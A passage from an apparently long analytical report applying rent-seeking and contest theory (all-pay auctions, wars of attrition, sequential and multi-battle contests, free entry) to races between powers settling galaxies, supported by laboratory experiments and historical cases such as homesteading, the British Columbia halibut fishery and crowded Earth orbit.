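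Excluding a competitor or capping bids can increase total spending in an all-pay auction. Suppose three powers have the same cost of effort but value a galaxy at 100, 10 and 10. Together they spend at most 5.5. If the power with the highest valuation withdraws, the other two become equal rivals and spend 10. If instead that power competes against only one of the others, a cap just below 5 prevents it from outbidding its rival. Both then bid up to the cap, and total spending rises from 5.5 to almost 10. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that neither effect occurs in a lottery contest.

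### Head starts and hidden strength

An advantage can also be a head start, which a rival must match before its own effort counts. Suppose two powers have equal costs, but one starts with a lead worth h units of effort. The other power will not spend more than V, so the leader can guarantee a win by spending V − h. In equilibrium, the leader gains h, the other power gains nothing, and together they spend V − h. A lead worth 30 percent of the prize reduces the loss to 70 percent of the prize, and a lead worth the whole prize prevents the contest.

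Being closer to a galaxy can give a power a very large head start. If two powers launch probes at the same time and one is a million light-years nearer, no amount of fuel will let the other overtake the nearer power's probe when that probe already travels at almost the speed of light. Most galaxies might then go to the nearest power without a contest, and the all-pay result would apply mainly to galaxies about equally far from two powers.

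So far each power has known exactly how strong the other is. Suppose instead that each knows only its own valuation of the galaxy, and that all valuations between 0 and 100 are equally likely. Each power then makes a definite bid that rises with its valuation. It doesn't need to bid at random, because rivals who don't know its valuation can't predict its bid. On average, two powers together spend 33 and the winner values the galaxy at 67, so half of the winner's value is lost. With ten powers the loss is 90 percent. In this example, part of the prize survives because a power can profit from being stronger than others suppose, but that part shrinks as more powers enter. It also disappears if valuations lie so close together that everyone can guess them.

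If the two powers could see each other's valuations, their average spending would fall from 33 to about 28. But they would be no better off, because the galaxy would sometimes go to the power that valued it less. They also could not easily share this information across intergalactic distances, since a power two million light-years away can observe its rival's strength only as it was two million years ago.

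### Wars of attrition

In a war of attrition, the rivals keep paying for as long as they compete, and the one that lasts longest wins. With two rivals, the winner stops paying once the loser gives up, so both pay the loser's bid.

In the equilibrium for two equal rivals, each expects to gain as much from holding on a little longer as it spends by doing so. If holding on means spending 1 percent of V, it is worth exactly that much when there is a 1 percent chance that the other side will give up in the meantime. If both sides give up at that rate, neither can improve on its plan. Each spends V/2 on average before the contest ends, so their combined expected spending equals the value of the whole prize, as in an all-pay auction. Hillman and Samet note that the same holds for any number of equal rivals.

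The actual losses can be much worse. No rival in an all-pay auction bids more than V, but spending in a war of attrition has no upper limit. With two equal rivals, their total spending exceeds V about 37 percent of the time. About 14 percent of the time, each side spends more than V, so even the winner would have done better by not competing. Neither side can recover what it has already spent, so those losses give it no reason to stop.

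A war of attrition can also end with no loss. If one side is sure to hold on until its losses exceed V, the other should give up immediately, and the determined side then loses nothing. Two equal rivals in an all-pay auction have no such equilibrium, because a bidder must pay its bid even if its rival bids nothing.

For space settlers, such a contest might begin when two fleets reach a galaxy at about the same time and neither can drive the other out. Both would keep spending on weapons and guards until one left. If Sandberg is right that a holder could ruin the galaxy before losing it, a late invader has little to gain from a siege. But if two fleets arrive together, it may be unclear which is the holder.

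### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik described the dollar auction in 1971 to show how sensible short-term decisions can add up to a ruinous result. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Bidding starts at 5 cents, which looks like a bargain. Later, one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. The player who is behind can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other player stops. The other player then faces the same choice, and the bidding can continue far past a dollar.

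Players who think further ahead need not lose on average. A player who is behind raises their own bid by 10 cents to overtake by 5 cents, and this raise breaks even if the opponent stops one time in ten. As in the war of attrition, earlier bids don't affect this calculation. An unlucky pair may still spend several dollars.

A settlement race would resemble a dollar auction if each power could see the other's launches and reply with faster probes. Suppose both are 10 million light-years from a galaxy. A probe travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light needs 11.1 million years to get there, and one at 99 percent needs 10.1 million. If the first power sends the slower probe, the second could launch the faster one almost a million years later and still arrive first. The first power might then try to overtake it with an even faster probe.

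The speed of light ends such exchanges sooner than any rule of the dollar auction does. A probe at 99 percent of light speed reaches the galaxy only about 100,000 years after a flash of light sent at its launch. News of the launch travels no faster than light, so if the powers are more than about 100,000 light-years apart, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the news arrives too late for any reply to succeed. Powers that far apart would have to choose their speeds without seeing each other's choices, as bidders do in an all-pay auction.

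## Budgets, entry and the order of moves

Two equal powers in an all-pay auction can use up the full value of a prize only if they already own that much. A firm that wants an import licence can borrow against the profit it expects, but powers competing for unclaimed stars cannot use stars they have not reached. Borrowing from a third power only moves existing matter between owners. What the rivals already own therefore limits the waste when the prize is very large, whatever the contest success function.

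### Spending what one owns

In Dai's model, two powers own half a galaxy each and compete for a second galaxy. The following calculation extends that model and is not Dai's own. Let the powers' combined starting stock be 1 and let the prize be worth V. In a lottery contest each power wants to spend V/4, so together they spend V/2 out of total resources of 1 + V. As long as they can afford it, the loss share is

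(V/2) / (1 + V)

The loss share rises with the prize V until it reaches one third at V = 2, where each power spends the entire half galaxy it owns. If the prize is larger, each power would like to spend more but has nothing left. Total spending then stays at 1, and the loss share is 1/(1 + V), which falls as V grows.

| Prize (V) | Spending in a lottery contest | Dissipation rate, lottery | Loss share, lottery | Loss share, all-pay auction |
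|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In an all-pay auction, the loss share peaks at a half, when the prize is worth as much as the two powers' combined stock. Once the prize V reaches 2, the two contests lose the same amount, because the powers spend all they own in both. Decisiveness, r, then hardly matters: at V = 1,000, each power spends its whole stock even when r is only 0.002, and the loss share is 0.1 percent.

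The real ratio could be far larger than 1,000. If two powers owned the Milky Way between them and used up all of it in one contest for everything else within reach, they would lose about one part in 20 billion of the total. Each would have exchanged half a galaxy for the equivalent of about ten billion galaxies.

Unequal budgets reduce the loss for moderate prizes. Suppose two powers own 0.9 and 0.1 and compete for a prize worth 2. The poorer power spends everything, while the richer one spends only 0.35 and takes 78 percent of the prize. The loss share is 15 percent, compared with 33 percent under equal budgets. Once the prize is worth ten times the combined stock, the richer power spends everything too. Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent dissipation when rent seekers are budget constrained*, study budget limits in Tullock's game and interpret the exponent r as a measure of economies of scale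 in rent-seeking. On that reading, a small budget hurts most when r is above 1, because the first units of effort then achieve very little.

The share lost is this small only in a single contest. If the winners can spend what they have won on the next contest, as in settlement by successive waves, the resources available to spend grow with the territory, and the budget limit no longer keeps most of the prize from being wasted.

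### Costs that rise faster than effort

A budget is an extreme kind of rising cost, because effort is possible up to the limit and impossible beyond it. Costs can also rise gradually. Economists call them convex when each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, as it might for a power that has used up its nearest fuel and must fetch more from further away. Effort and cost are then different quantities, so the dissipation rate has to count cost, as Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020) do in *Rent dissipation in share contests*.

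Azrieli and Chambers give an example in which the rate depends on the size of the prize. A very large number of contestants compete, and a fraction k of them win a prize worth V each. An effort of e costs A · e². Luck adds a random amount to each contestant's effort, and those whose total exceeds a threshold win. The dissipation rate is

V · d² / (4Ak)

where d measures how much a little more effort raises a contestant's chance of passing the threshold. If the prize doubles, each contestant doubles its effort, which makes its cost four times as large. The cost therefore takes up twice as large a fraction of the prize. Contestants who waste 10 percent of a prize of 100 would waste 20 percent of a prize of 200.

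Azrieli and Chambers conclude that the rate exceeds one when the prize is large enough. That seems to be a mistake, because Azrieli and Chambers also note that contestants can stay out without losing anything, and nobody would join a contest at an expected loss. The formula must stop describing an equilibrium before the rate exceeds one.

Convex costs alone do not make the rate depend on the prize. Under Tullock's formula with r = 1, two equal rivals with quadratic costs waste 25 percent of a prize of any size, half as much as with linear costs. The rate stays constant because Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of efforts, so luck matters just as much when both rivals scale up their efforts equally. In Azrieli and Chambers' example, the random amount stays the same size, so it matters less as efforts grow, and a larger prize makes the contest more decisive.

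The fraction of the prize that rivals waste can also fall as the prize grows. Under Tullock's formula, this fraction is the usual rate divided by the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1 percent. The divisor is always 2 for quadratic costs, but for the energy of a probe it keeps growing as the probe's speed nears that of light. If a power's chances depended on the ratio of speeds, a larger prize would therefore lead rivals to send faster probes and waste a smaller fraction of it.

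### Free entry

The number of rivals has so far been given in advance. Suppose instead that any number of equal powers may join a lottery contest, and that each pays an entry cost F, perhaps for its first launcher, before it chooses its effort. With n rivals in the contest, each expects a gain of V/n² after paying for its effort. More powers join as long as this gain covers the entry cost, so entry stops when

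V/n² = F

The rivals' combined effort at that point is V − V/n. Their combined entry costs are n times F, which is V/n. The two add up to V, so the rivals use up the whole prize.

If the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 1, ten powers join and together spend 90 on effort and 10 on entry. If entry costs 4, five join and together spend 80 on effort and 20 on entry.

Making a contest less decisive reduces effort, but it does not save the prize when others are free to enter. When r is 1 or less, effort alone consumes at most a fraction r of the prize. But low effort leaves each participant a good profit, which attracts more participants until their entry costs have consumed it. With a prize of 100, r = 0.1 and an entry cost of 1, about 90 participants join, and together they spend about 10 on effort and 90 on entry.

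The loss is a little smaller in practice, because the number of rivals must be a whole number. With an entry cost of 12, two powers enter and a third stays out, since it would gain only 11.1 from the contest. The two spend 50 on effort and 24 on entry, leaving 26 percent of the prize. Entry costs above 25 change the outcome more. If powers decide one at a time whether to enter, the first to enter has the prize to itself, because a second would gain at most 25 from the contest. The only loss is one entry cost, which a lone settler would have to pay anyway.

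Equal entrants are also essential. A power that can enter with fewer resources than the last one to join keeps the difference, much as Rogerson found for favoured firms. Newcomers also need resources to compete with. If entry took one star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would attract about 316,000 powers, and each would have to own about 316,000 stars to make the effort that the model predicts. Copying AI systems might make entry easier, if the copies competed with each other, but copying alone does not supply the stars.

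### Rivals who move in turn

A few rivals can also come close to full dissipation if they move one after another and each sees what the earlier ones have spent. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2024) solves the lottery contest for any number of equal rivals and any order of moves, with each rival choosing its effort once.

| Rivals | Dissipation rate, all at once | Dissipation rate, one after another |
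|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 75% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 80% | 95.9% |

It takes 24 rivals moving at once to spend as much in total as five who move in turn, and 14 rivals moving in turn spend more than 16,000 rivals moving at once. Each extra rival in a long sequence roughly halves the share of the prize left after subtracting everyone's spending.

Early movers spend more because their effort discourages the rivals who move after them. If the earlier movers have spent 49 percent of the prize's value, the last mover does best by spending 21 percent, for a total of 70 percent. If they have spent 64 percent, the last mover does best by spending 16 percent, for a total of 80 percent. The extra 15 points of early effort cut the last mover's effort by 5 points, so the total rises by 10.

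When an earlier rival adds effort, later rivals cut theirs, but never by enough to fully offset the increase. Hinnosaar argues that a rival's gain equals its own effort multiplied by a number that shrinks as total effort grows. If a rival could reduce the total by adding effort, both its effort and the multiplier would rise, so it would keep adding effort until doing so no longer reduced the total.

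The standard method starts with the last mover and works back, finding each rival's best reply to what earlier rivals have spent. The formulas are already very messy with three rivals. Hinnosaar instead works out, for each possible final total, what the earlier rivals must have spent. Let X be total effort as a fraction of the prize.

1. The last mover's best reply leads to a total of X only if the first two rivals have spent X² between them, as in the example above (0.49 leads to 0.7).
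2. Given that reply, the second mover's best choice leads to X only if the first mover has spent X²(2X − 1).
3. Nobody has spent anything before the first mover, and its own best choice therefore requires X²(6X² − 6X + 1) = 0. The largest solution, X = 0.789, is the equilibrium.

These expressions imply that the three rivals, in the order they move, spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7 percent of the prize and expect to gain 9.6, 7.0 and 4.5 percent. Earlier movers do better than later ones, but all three do worse than if they had moved simultaneously, when each would expect to gain 11.1 percent. If only the first mover's effort is visible and the other two then choose at the same time, the first mover expects to gain 12.5 percent, more than in the simultaneous contest.

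When two rivals are equal, the order of moves makes no difference. Each spends a quarter of the prize, and near that point a small change in the leader's effort barely changes the follower's best reply, so the leader has no reason to spend more.

In an earlier draft, Hinnosaar (2018) presents the result as an answer to an old difficulty in the study of rent-seeking. Models with simultaneous effort could explain full dissipation only with an unrealistic number of rivals, whereas five to ten rivals moving in turn come very close to it. In a lottery contest between settlers, visible launches would therefore increase the waste, so powers too far apart to see each other's launches in time would waste less than neighbours who watched each other.

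This depends on luck playing a large part in the outcome. In an all-pay auction between two equal powers, where one bids first and the other sees the bid, the second will outbid anything below V. The first therefore gains nothing by bidding, and if it bids nothing, the second takes the galaxy with a bid of almost nothing. The first could also bid the full V and break even, but that would use up the whole value of the prize. Letting one power see the other's bid can thus prevent nearly all the waste in the all-pay auction, which is the most wasteful contest when bids are simultaneous.

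The advantage of moving early can disappear too. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information*, study all-pay auctions in which rivals arrive over time and each has private information. They prove that a later mover always expects a larger payoff. It knows which bids it has to beat and can save its effort if they are too high.

### Contests with many battles

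Rivals may also meet repeatedly, learning who won each battle before the next begins. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models two equal players who fight a series of battles for a single prize. They choose a new effort in each battle, and the results of the battles determine who wins the prize. The success functions allowed in each battle include Tullock's formula with r up to 1.

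Even in a long series, contestants may spend less than the prize is worth, because in many such contests an early win makes the rest of the series one-sided. Economists call this the discouragement effect. A best-of-three contest with r = 1 is an example.

- In the first battle, each player spends 16.4 percent of the prize.
- The winner then needs one more victory. It spends 14.1 percent in the second battle, while the player who is behind spends only 4.7 percent and has a 1 in 4 chance of levelling the score.
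- If the score is level, each spends 25 percent in the deciding battle.

In a best-of-three contest, total effort averages 64 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent in a single battle. The increase is limited because the player who loses the first battle has only a 1 in 8 chance of winning overall and so puts in less effort. A best-of-five contest also wastes about 64 percent.

Deng and colleagues prove that this ceiling applies to best-of contests with any number of battles. Total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize that is less than one. The same is true of a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead. As the required lead grows, a player who falls far enough behind practically gives up, even if the leader is still far from winning.

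They trace the effect to exchangeability, meaning that the order of past wins and losses makes no difference. A player with two wins and a loss in a best-of-seven series is equally well placed whatever order they came in. An early win therefore counts as much late in the series as a recent one, and leads can build up without limit.

The opposite happens if a player must win K battles in a row. One defeat then wipes out the leader's streak, so the player who is behind has a good reason to keep fighting. When K is 2, the players waste about 68 percent of the prize at r = 1, and the waste approaches 100 percent as K grows.

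### When leads do not last

Transient dominance is Deng and colleagues' general condition for almost-full dissipation. For a small threshold such as 1 percent, it requires that, with a probability of at least 99 percent, each player will at some point before the end be in a position so weak that its expected future gain is no more than 1 percent of the prize.

Transient dominance leads to waste because a player has only spent effort before it reaches its weak position, and from then on it expects to gain at most 1 percent of the prize. The chance that it never reaches such a position is also at most 1 percent, which adds at most another 1 percent of the prize to its expected gain. Each player therefore expects to gain no more than 2 percent of the prize, so together they must spend at least 96 percent of it. Deng and colleagues also prove the converse, that almost-full dissipation cannot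 occur without transient dominance.

If a tug-of-war has a fixed probability, even a small one, of returning to a level score after each battle, the players waste nearly the whole prize once the lead required for victory is large enough.

The iterated incumbency contest applies the idea to rivals in a changing environment. A coin toss makes one player the incumbent. In each of many rounds, conditions may change, and if they do, the challenger can fight for the incumbent's place on unfavourable terms, such as having to win five battles before the incumbent wins one. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round gets the prize.

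A strong advantage for the incumbent increases waste in this repeated contest, although it would reduce waste in a single one. The challenger's position is worth very little, so an incumbent will spend heavily to avoid falling into it. Over enough rounds, the incumbent will still almost certainly lose its place, so dominance is transient and both players spend some time in the weak position. Deng and colleagues compare this with Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, which dominated their markets until new technology changed what customers wanted.

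### Competition for star after star

In all these multi-battle models, the only prize comes at the end, whereas each star is valuable in itself. If winning one star did not help a power win the next, every star would be a separate contest. Two equal powers in lottery contests would waste half the value of each star. There would be no discouragement effect, so a power that had lost the last thousand stars would fight as hard as its rival for the next one.

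Stars probably help a power win more stars, because it can turn them into probes and send more than its rival to the next one. The order of its victories matters little, except that early wins are more valuable because those stars have had longer to produce probes. If Sandberg is right that a claim is secure once made, the leader also keeps what it has. This competition is much closer to a best-of series or a tug-of-war than to a contest in which one defeat wipes out a lead, and some of the prize should survive because the weaker power gives up.

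The iterated incumbency contest better fits an earlier period, when the powers are still inventing new technology. A faster engine could make an existing fleet obsolete and give the trailing power another chance. Civilisations that have already reached the limits of technology, as Sandberg assumes, would have few such advances left to make. Nor would a new engine reopen the contest for stars that already had a secure owner, so nearly full dissipation could apply only to what remained unclaimed.

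Where leads last, contestants spend the most early on. In the best-of-three example, the first battle accounts for just over half of the total effort on average. Settlers would have the strongest reason to spend on the first few stars, but they would also own the least then, so their budgets would limit them most at that stage.

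## Losses in laboratory contests and historical resource races

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the equilibrium formulas predict, and groups of at least four often spend more in total than the prize is worth. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Lobbyists appear to spend very little compared with what they win, while homesteaders and fishers lost much of the value of free land and fish by arriving too early, building too much or working too fast.

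### Lottery contests with real money

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of the lottery contest in 1989. Pairs of people competed for $8, and the equilibrium effort was $2 each. The players spent significantly more than that on average, and their efforts varied widely. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveyed 30 lottery experiments with equal players. In 28 of them, players overbid, meaning that their average effort was significantly above the equilibrium. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent.

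Overbidding of 72 percent would raise the dissipation rate for two rivals from 50 to 86 percent. Larger groups tend to overbid by more. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues that varied only the number of players. The last column of the table combines their results with the equilibrium rates.

| Players | Dissipation rate in equilibrium | Overbidding | Dissipation rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
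| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Nine players together spent almost three times what the prize was worth, which no equilibrium allows.

Players' spending limits also affect how much they bid. In a 2011 experiment by Sheremeta, four people competed for a prize of 120, so the equilibrium effort was 22.5 each. Players with an allowance of 60 spent 29.3 on average, a dissipation rate of 98 percent, while players with an allowance of 40 spent 21.0, a rate of 70 percent. Both allowances were well above the equilibrium effort, so in theory the difference between them should not have affected spending. The two surveyed studies that found no overbidding both had tight spending limits. In one, players could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72.

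Researchers disagree about whether overbidding keeps rising as the allowance grows. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in a comment on *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, point out that Sheremeta assumed a straight-line relationship between the two. A model of random mistakes predicts that the effect levels off at larger allowances, and another group of experimenters found that overbidding eventually falls.

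### An all-pay auction among students

In *All-pay auctions* (2006), Gneezy and Smorodinsky tested the simplest form of the all-pay auction. They divided 120 economics undergraduates into five groups of 4, five of 8 and five of 12. Each student started with 1,000 points, worth about $13.50. In each of ten rounds, every student wrote down a bid for a prize of 100 points, and an assistant read out all the bids before the next round began.

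In equilibrium, the bids should add up to 100 points on average, whatever the size of the group. In the first round, the students bid a total of about 250 points in groups of four and 490 in groups of twelve. By the tenth round, the totals had fallen to 205 and 240, still more than twice the value of the prize. Total bids exceeded the prize in 141 of the 150 rounds, whereas equilibrium bidders would exceed it about half the time.

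The winning bid exceeded the prize's value of 100 in only 8 rounds, though it was 90 or more in 129. Most of the waste came from losing bids, and 102 of the 120 students lost points overall. The most successful student gained 19 points.

The theory's prediction about group size was more accurate. By the last round, total bids no longer differed significantly between small and large groups, as the equilibrium predicts. Many students in the larger groups had stopped bidding, and groups of every size averaged only three to five active bidders.

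The loss share was small throughout because the students held far more points than the prize was worth. Twelve students began with a total of 12,000 points, and the 490 they spent in the first round was about 4 percent of everything at stake, including the prize.

*An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction* reports that repeating the auction reduces overbidding but does not eliminate it. Bids matched the equilibrium only when the experimenters also dealt with active participation, the tendency of people to bid because they came to the experiment to do so. Some experiments with two bidders have found no overbidding, so the results for groups of four to twelve may overstate how much two evenly matched powers would overbid.

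The theory predicts the direction of changes in effort better than the amount of effort. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that total effort rises with the size of the prize and falls when the players are less equal or when luck matters more. In a series of battles, effort also falls as one player gets further ahead. Results on turn-taking are less consistent. Second movers often try to equalise the chances of winning instead of maximising their own gain, so the first mover does not always have the advantage that theory predicts.

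### Why people overspend, and who else would

One explanation is that players make mistakes. Someone who picked an effort at random would spend half their allowance on average, which would have been 30 or 20 in Sheremeta's experiment, close to the actual 29.3 and 21.0. Mistakes also cost little. A player who spends twice the equilibrium amount against three others who play correctly still expects 40 percent of the equilibrium gain. And because each round ends in a win or a loss, players cannot easily tell whether their effort was too high. When experimenters divide the prize in proportion to effort, players get clearer feedback and their efforts come closer to the equilibrium.

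An organisation with good analysts, or an AI system that could solve the game, should make fewer such mistakes. But it would need to know how decisive the contest was, and it might not get any practice rounds before a race for a galaxy.

Some people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked players to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent of them spent money on it. Those who did had tended to spend more on the real prize. Some may have bid only because the experimenter asked them to. A machine would behave like this only if its designers or its training had made it value winning.

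A third explanation, that players want to do better than their rivals, applies more readily to states. Mago and colleagues classed 67 percent of their subjects as status seekers, who care about the gap between their own payoff and other people's. If two equal powers in a lottery contest care only about this gap, each unit of the prize that one power takes counts twice, because the other power loses it. Each then spends V/2 instead of V/4, so together they spend the full value of the prize. A power that fears a stronger neighbour might have good reasons for such preferences, and calculating better would not remove those preferences.

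Any rival that misjudges its own technology could be overconfident. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) model players who overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. Moderate overconfidence raises effort and can push total spending above the value of the prize. Extreme overconfidence lowers effort, because players believe a little will be enough. More overconfidence always attracts more entrants.

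People also tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones, which can reduce spending. According to Sheremeta's calculations with a standard model of this bias, two rivals would each spend only 13 percent of the prize instead of the equilibrium 25 percent, while fifteen rivals would spend slightly more than the equilibrium amount. The bias might help explain why large groups overbid more, but it cannot explain why pairs overbid.

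Whether organisations overbid seems to depend on how they make decisions. In *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests*, Sheremeta and Zhang (2009) had groups agree on a joint bid, and the groups bid 25 percent less than individuals did. They learned to bid less by talking the decision over. But when team members each decide separately how much to contribute, overbidding is even worse than between individuals, perhaps because people combine loyalty to their own side with hostility to the other. A company's board is more like a group that bids jointly, while a nation of volunteers is more like a team whose members decide separately. For AI systems, experiments with language models are more direct evidence than any result with students.

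Contestants spend much less when they can talk to each other. Sheremeta describes experiments in which two contestants who could communicate usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, contestants avoided the contest by making a side payment or tossing a coin, even when they were not bound to accept the result.

In laboratory rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins but luck affects each performance, average effort is close to the predicted level rather than above it. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, suggest several possible reasons. Costs in these experiments usually rise faster than effort, large random shocks may discourage players, and a player who makes no effort can still win.

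These players all competed for small sums, often with money from the experimenter. People who have to earn their allowance spend less of it, so powers that used up their own stars to compete might overbid less than students do. The experiments test how well people play under known rules, but we can't learn from them what rules would govern an interstellar race.

### Large rents and small lobbying budgets

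Field estimates of the size of rent-seeking seem to differ partly because they measure different things. Krueger's 1974 figures measure the rents themselves. She estimated that rents in India in 1964 came to about 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences accounted for 10.3 billion of this. An Indian government committee on corruption had reported that a licence was worth between 100 and 500 percent of its face value, and Krueger cautiously assumed that the rents came to 75 percent of the value of imports. She added smaller amounts for price-controlled goods, rationed bank credit, public investment and the railways.

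For Turkey, she compared the wholesale prices of a sample of goods with the cost of importing them. She estimated from the difference that import licences alone created rents of about 15 percent of national product in 1968.

Krueger's figures measure only the value of the rents that firms competed for, so they don't show that rivals spend more than a prize is worth, although Gneezy and Smorodinsky mention them as evidence of this. India lost about 7 percent of its income if firms spent the full value of the rents competing for them, as Krueger assumed, but less than 1 percent if they spent only a tenth of it.

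Studies of lobbying find surprisingly little spending. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, put campaign spending in the 2000 American elections at about $3 billion, when the federal government was spending close to $2 trillion a year. They argue that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics rather than to buy a policy.

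*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examines a 2004 US law that temporarily reduced the tax on profits brought home from abroad. Firms that lobbied for the law saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying. If the tax saving was the whole prize and lobbying was the only effort, the dissipation rate was below half a percent.

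The true rate could be higher, because lobbying budgets leave out a lot, including managers' time and factories that firms build only to qualify for licences, like the idle plant that Krueger described. A study of a successful campaign also leaves out those who lobbied for something else and failed. On the other hand, some of what firms spend on politics is a transfer rather than a loss. It is therefore hard to say how much of a political rent competition consumes, but the omissions would have to be enormous to bring the rate in the tax case close to one.

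Neither kind of estimate applies directly to competition in space. Lobbyists compete for a government's decision, and the government can refuse new applicants and punish anyone who takes the prize by force. Powers competing for unclaimed galaxies might have no such authority above them. The percentages of national income are also low partly because the rents were small compared with the economy, which would not be true of the reachable galaxies.

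### Land claimed too early

Homesteading is closer to a settlement race, because people could win land by getting there first. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, an American settler could claim 160 acres of public land for a small fee by living on it and farming it for five years. The land was unclaimed only in American law, since Native Americans had been living on much of it. Anderson and Hill (1990) argue in *The Race for Property Rights* that giving land away like this made people settle before farming was worthwhile, and that the cost of settling early used up the land's value.

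A simple calculation made for this report gives an idea of how early settlers would move in. Suppose a remote farm would lose money now, but its yearly profit improves by $10 every year as railways and towns come closer. A secure owner would wait until the farm could break even, when it would be worth $4,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent. If the only way to own the farm is to settle it, someone will move in a little earlier to get ahead of the others, and someone else earlier still. With equal settlers, this stops only when settling yields no gain, which happens 20 years before the break-even date. The first settler starts out losing $200 a year, and the early losses cancel the whole value of the later profits.

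The government could have avoided this by auctioning the land in advance. The buyer would have paid up to the full value of the farm, but the payment would have been a transfer, and the buyer could have waited for the right year to start farming.

The Oklahoma land rush of 1889 had a fixed starting time, so rivals could not lawfully gain by arriving years early, but they could still waste the prize in other ways. About 50,000 people gathered for two million acres, enough for some 12,000 farms of 160 acres. They competed with fast horses and good starting positions, and some entered before the signal. Disputes over who had arrived first continued in the courts for years.

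Settlers who could farm poor land more cheaply than others, or who had worse opportunities elsewhere, kept part of the land's value. People filed about four million homestead claims but completed only about 1.6 million. The low completion rate is consistent with people settling too early, but drought, bad luck and fraud also ended many claims. Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, argues that early settlement was useful to the government because settlers secured disputed territory more cheaply than an army could. If he is right, part of the apparent waste was spending on defence.

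The history shows that rivals can use up the value of a prize just by starting too soon, even if they never fight or build anything useless. It is less certain that an early start would be wasteful in space. Little was lost by leaving prairie empty for 20 years, but unused stars keep burning their fuel and galaxies keep moving out of range, so even a settler with no rivals would leave early. The law also limited each homesteader to 160 acres, while a power that could turn its first stars into more probes would have much more to gain from an early claim.

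### Fish caught too fast

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) explained why fishers can work a rich fishing ground and earn almost nothing from it. When anyone may fish, boats keep joining as long as the average boat makes a profit, and newcomers ignore how much they reduce everyone else's catch.

Suppose a boat costs $20,000 a year to run and, when n boats share a fishing ground, each catches fish worth 100 − n thousand dollars. Forty boats would catch $2.4 million worth of fish at a cost of $800,000, for the highest possible profit of $1.6 million. With open access, boats keep arriving until there are 80. They cost $1.6 million to run and catch fish worth $1.6 million, so the profit is zero. Half of the lost profit was spent on the extra boats, and the other half was lost because overfishing reduced the catch. The dissipation rate counts only the resources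 that rivals spend, so it would miss the loss from overfishing.

Regulation of British Columbia's halibut fishery protected the fish, but competition between boats still wasted profit. Canadian authorities limited the number of licences in 1979 and closed the season each year once the fleet had caught a fixed total. Crews then raced to catch as much as possible before the closure. Boat owners hired more crew and bought better gear, and the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 in 1990. Crews went out in dangerous weather, and buyers had to freeze most of a year's catch because it arrived all at once.

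In 1991 the authorities gave each boat in the British Columbia halibut fishery its own share of the total catch. Since no boat could take another's fish, there was no reason to hurry, and the season lengthened to more than 200 days. *The Effects of Individual Vessel Quotas in the British Columbia Halibut Fishery* (Casey, Dewees and colleagues, 1995) reports that the proportion of halibut sold fresh, at a better price, rose from 42 to 94 percent. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries that had adopted such shares with similar ones that had not, and found that shares lengthened the season on average.

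Individual shares can start another contest before they take effect, because fishers who expect regulators to base the shares on past catches have a reason to fish harder.

The halibut case is good evidence that the rules caused the waste, because the same people fished the same waters before and after the rules changed. The remedy worked because a government could count each boat's catch and punish cheating. Two powers millions of light-years apart could agree on how to share the galaxies between them, but neither would see a violation until long after it happened.

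### Satellites in a crowded orbit

Low Earth orbit is a modern open-access resource. A company that launches a satellite pays for the rocket but not for the collision risk its satellite adds for everyone else. Collisions also produce debris that can destroy more satellites. Companies therefore have a reason to launch too many satellites.

Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, combined an economic model of commercial launches with a physical model of debris. They projected that the satellite industry would be worth about $600 billion in 2040 if nothing changed, and about $3 trillion with a yearly fee on every satellite in orbit. The best fee would rise by 14 percent a year and reach about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. On these figures, open access destroys about four fifths of the value that orbit could provide.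 The fee is a transfer, so it is not part of the loss.

These projections depend on assumptions about demand and debris that nobody can yet check. The industry has also changed. Some companies now operate thousands of satellites, which gives them a reason to avoid collisions among their own, but they still ignore the risk to others. Guyot, Rao and Rouillon (2023) model competition between a few large constellations and conclude that it, too, reduces the economic benefits of using orbit.

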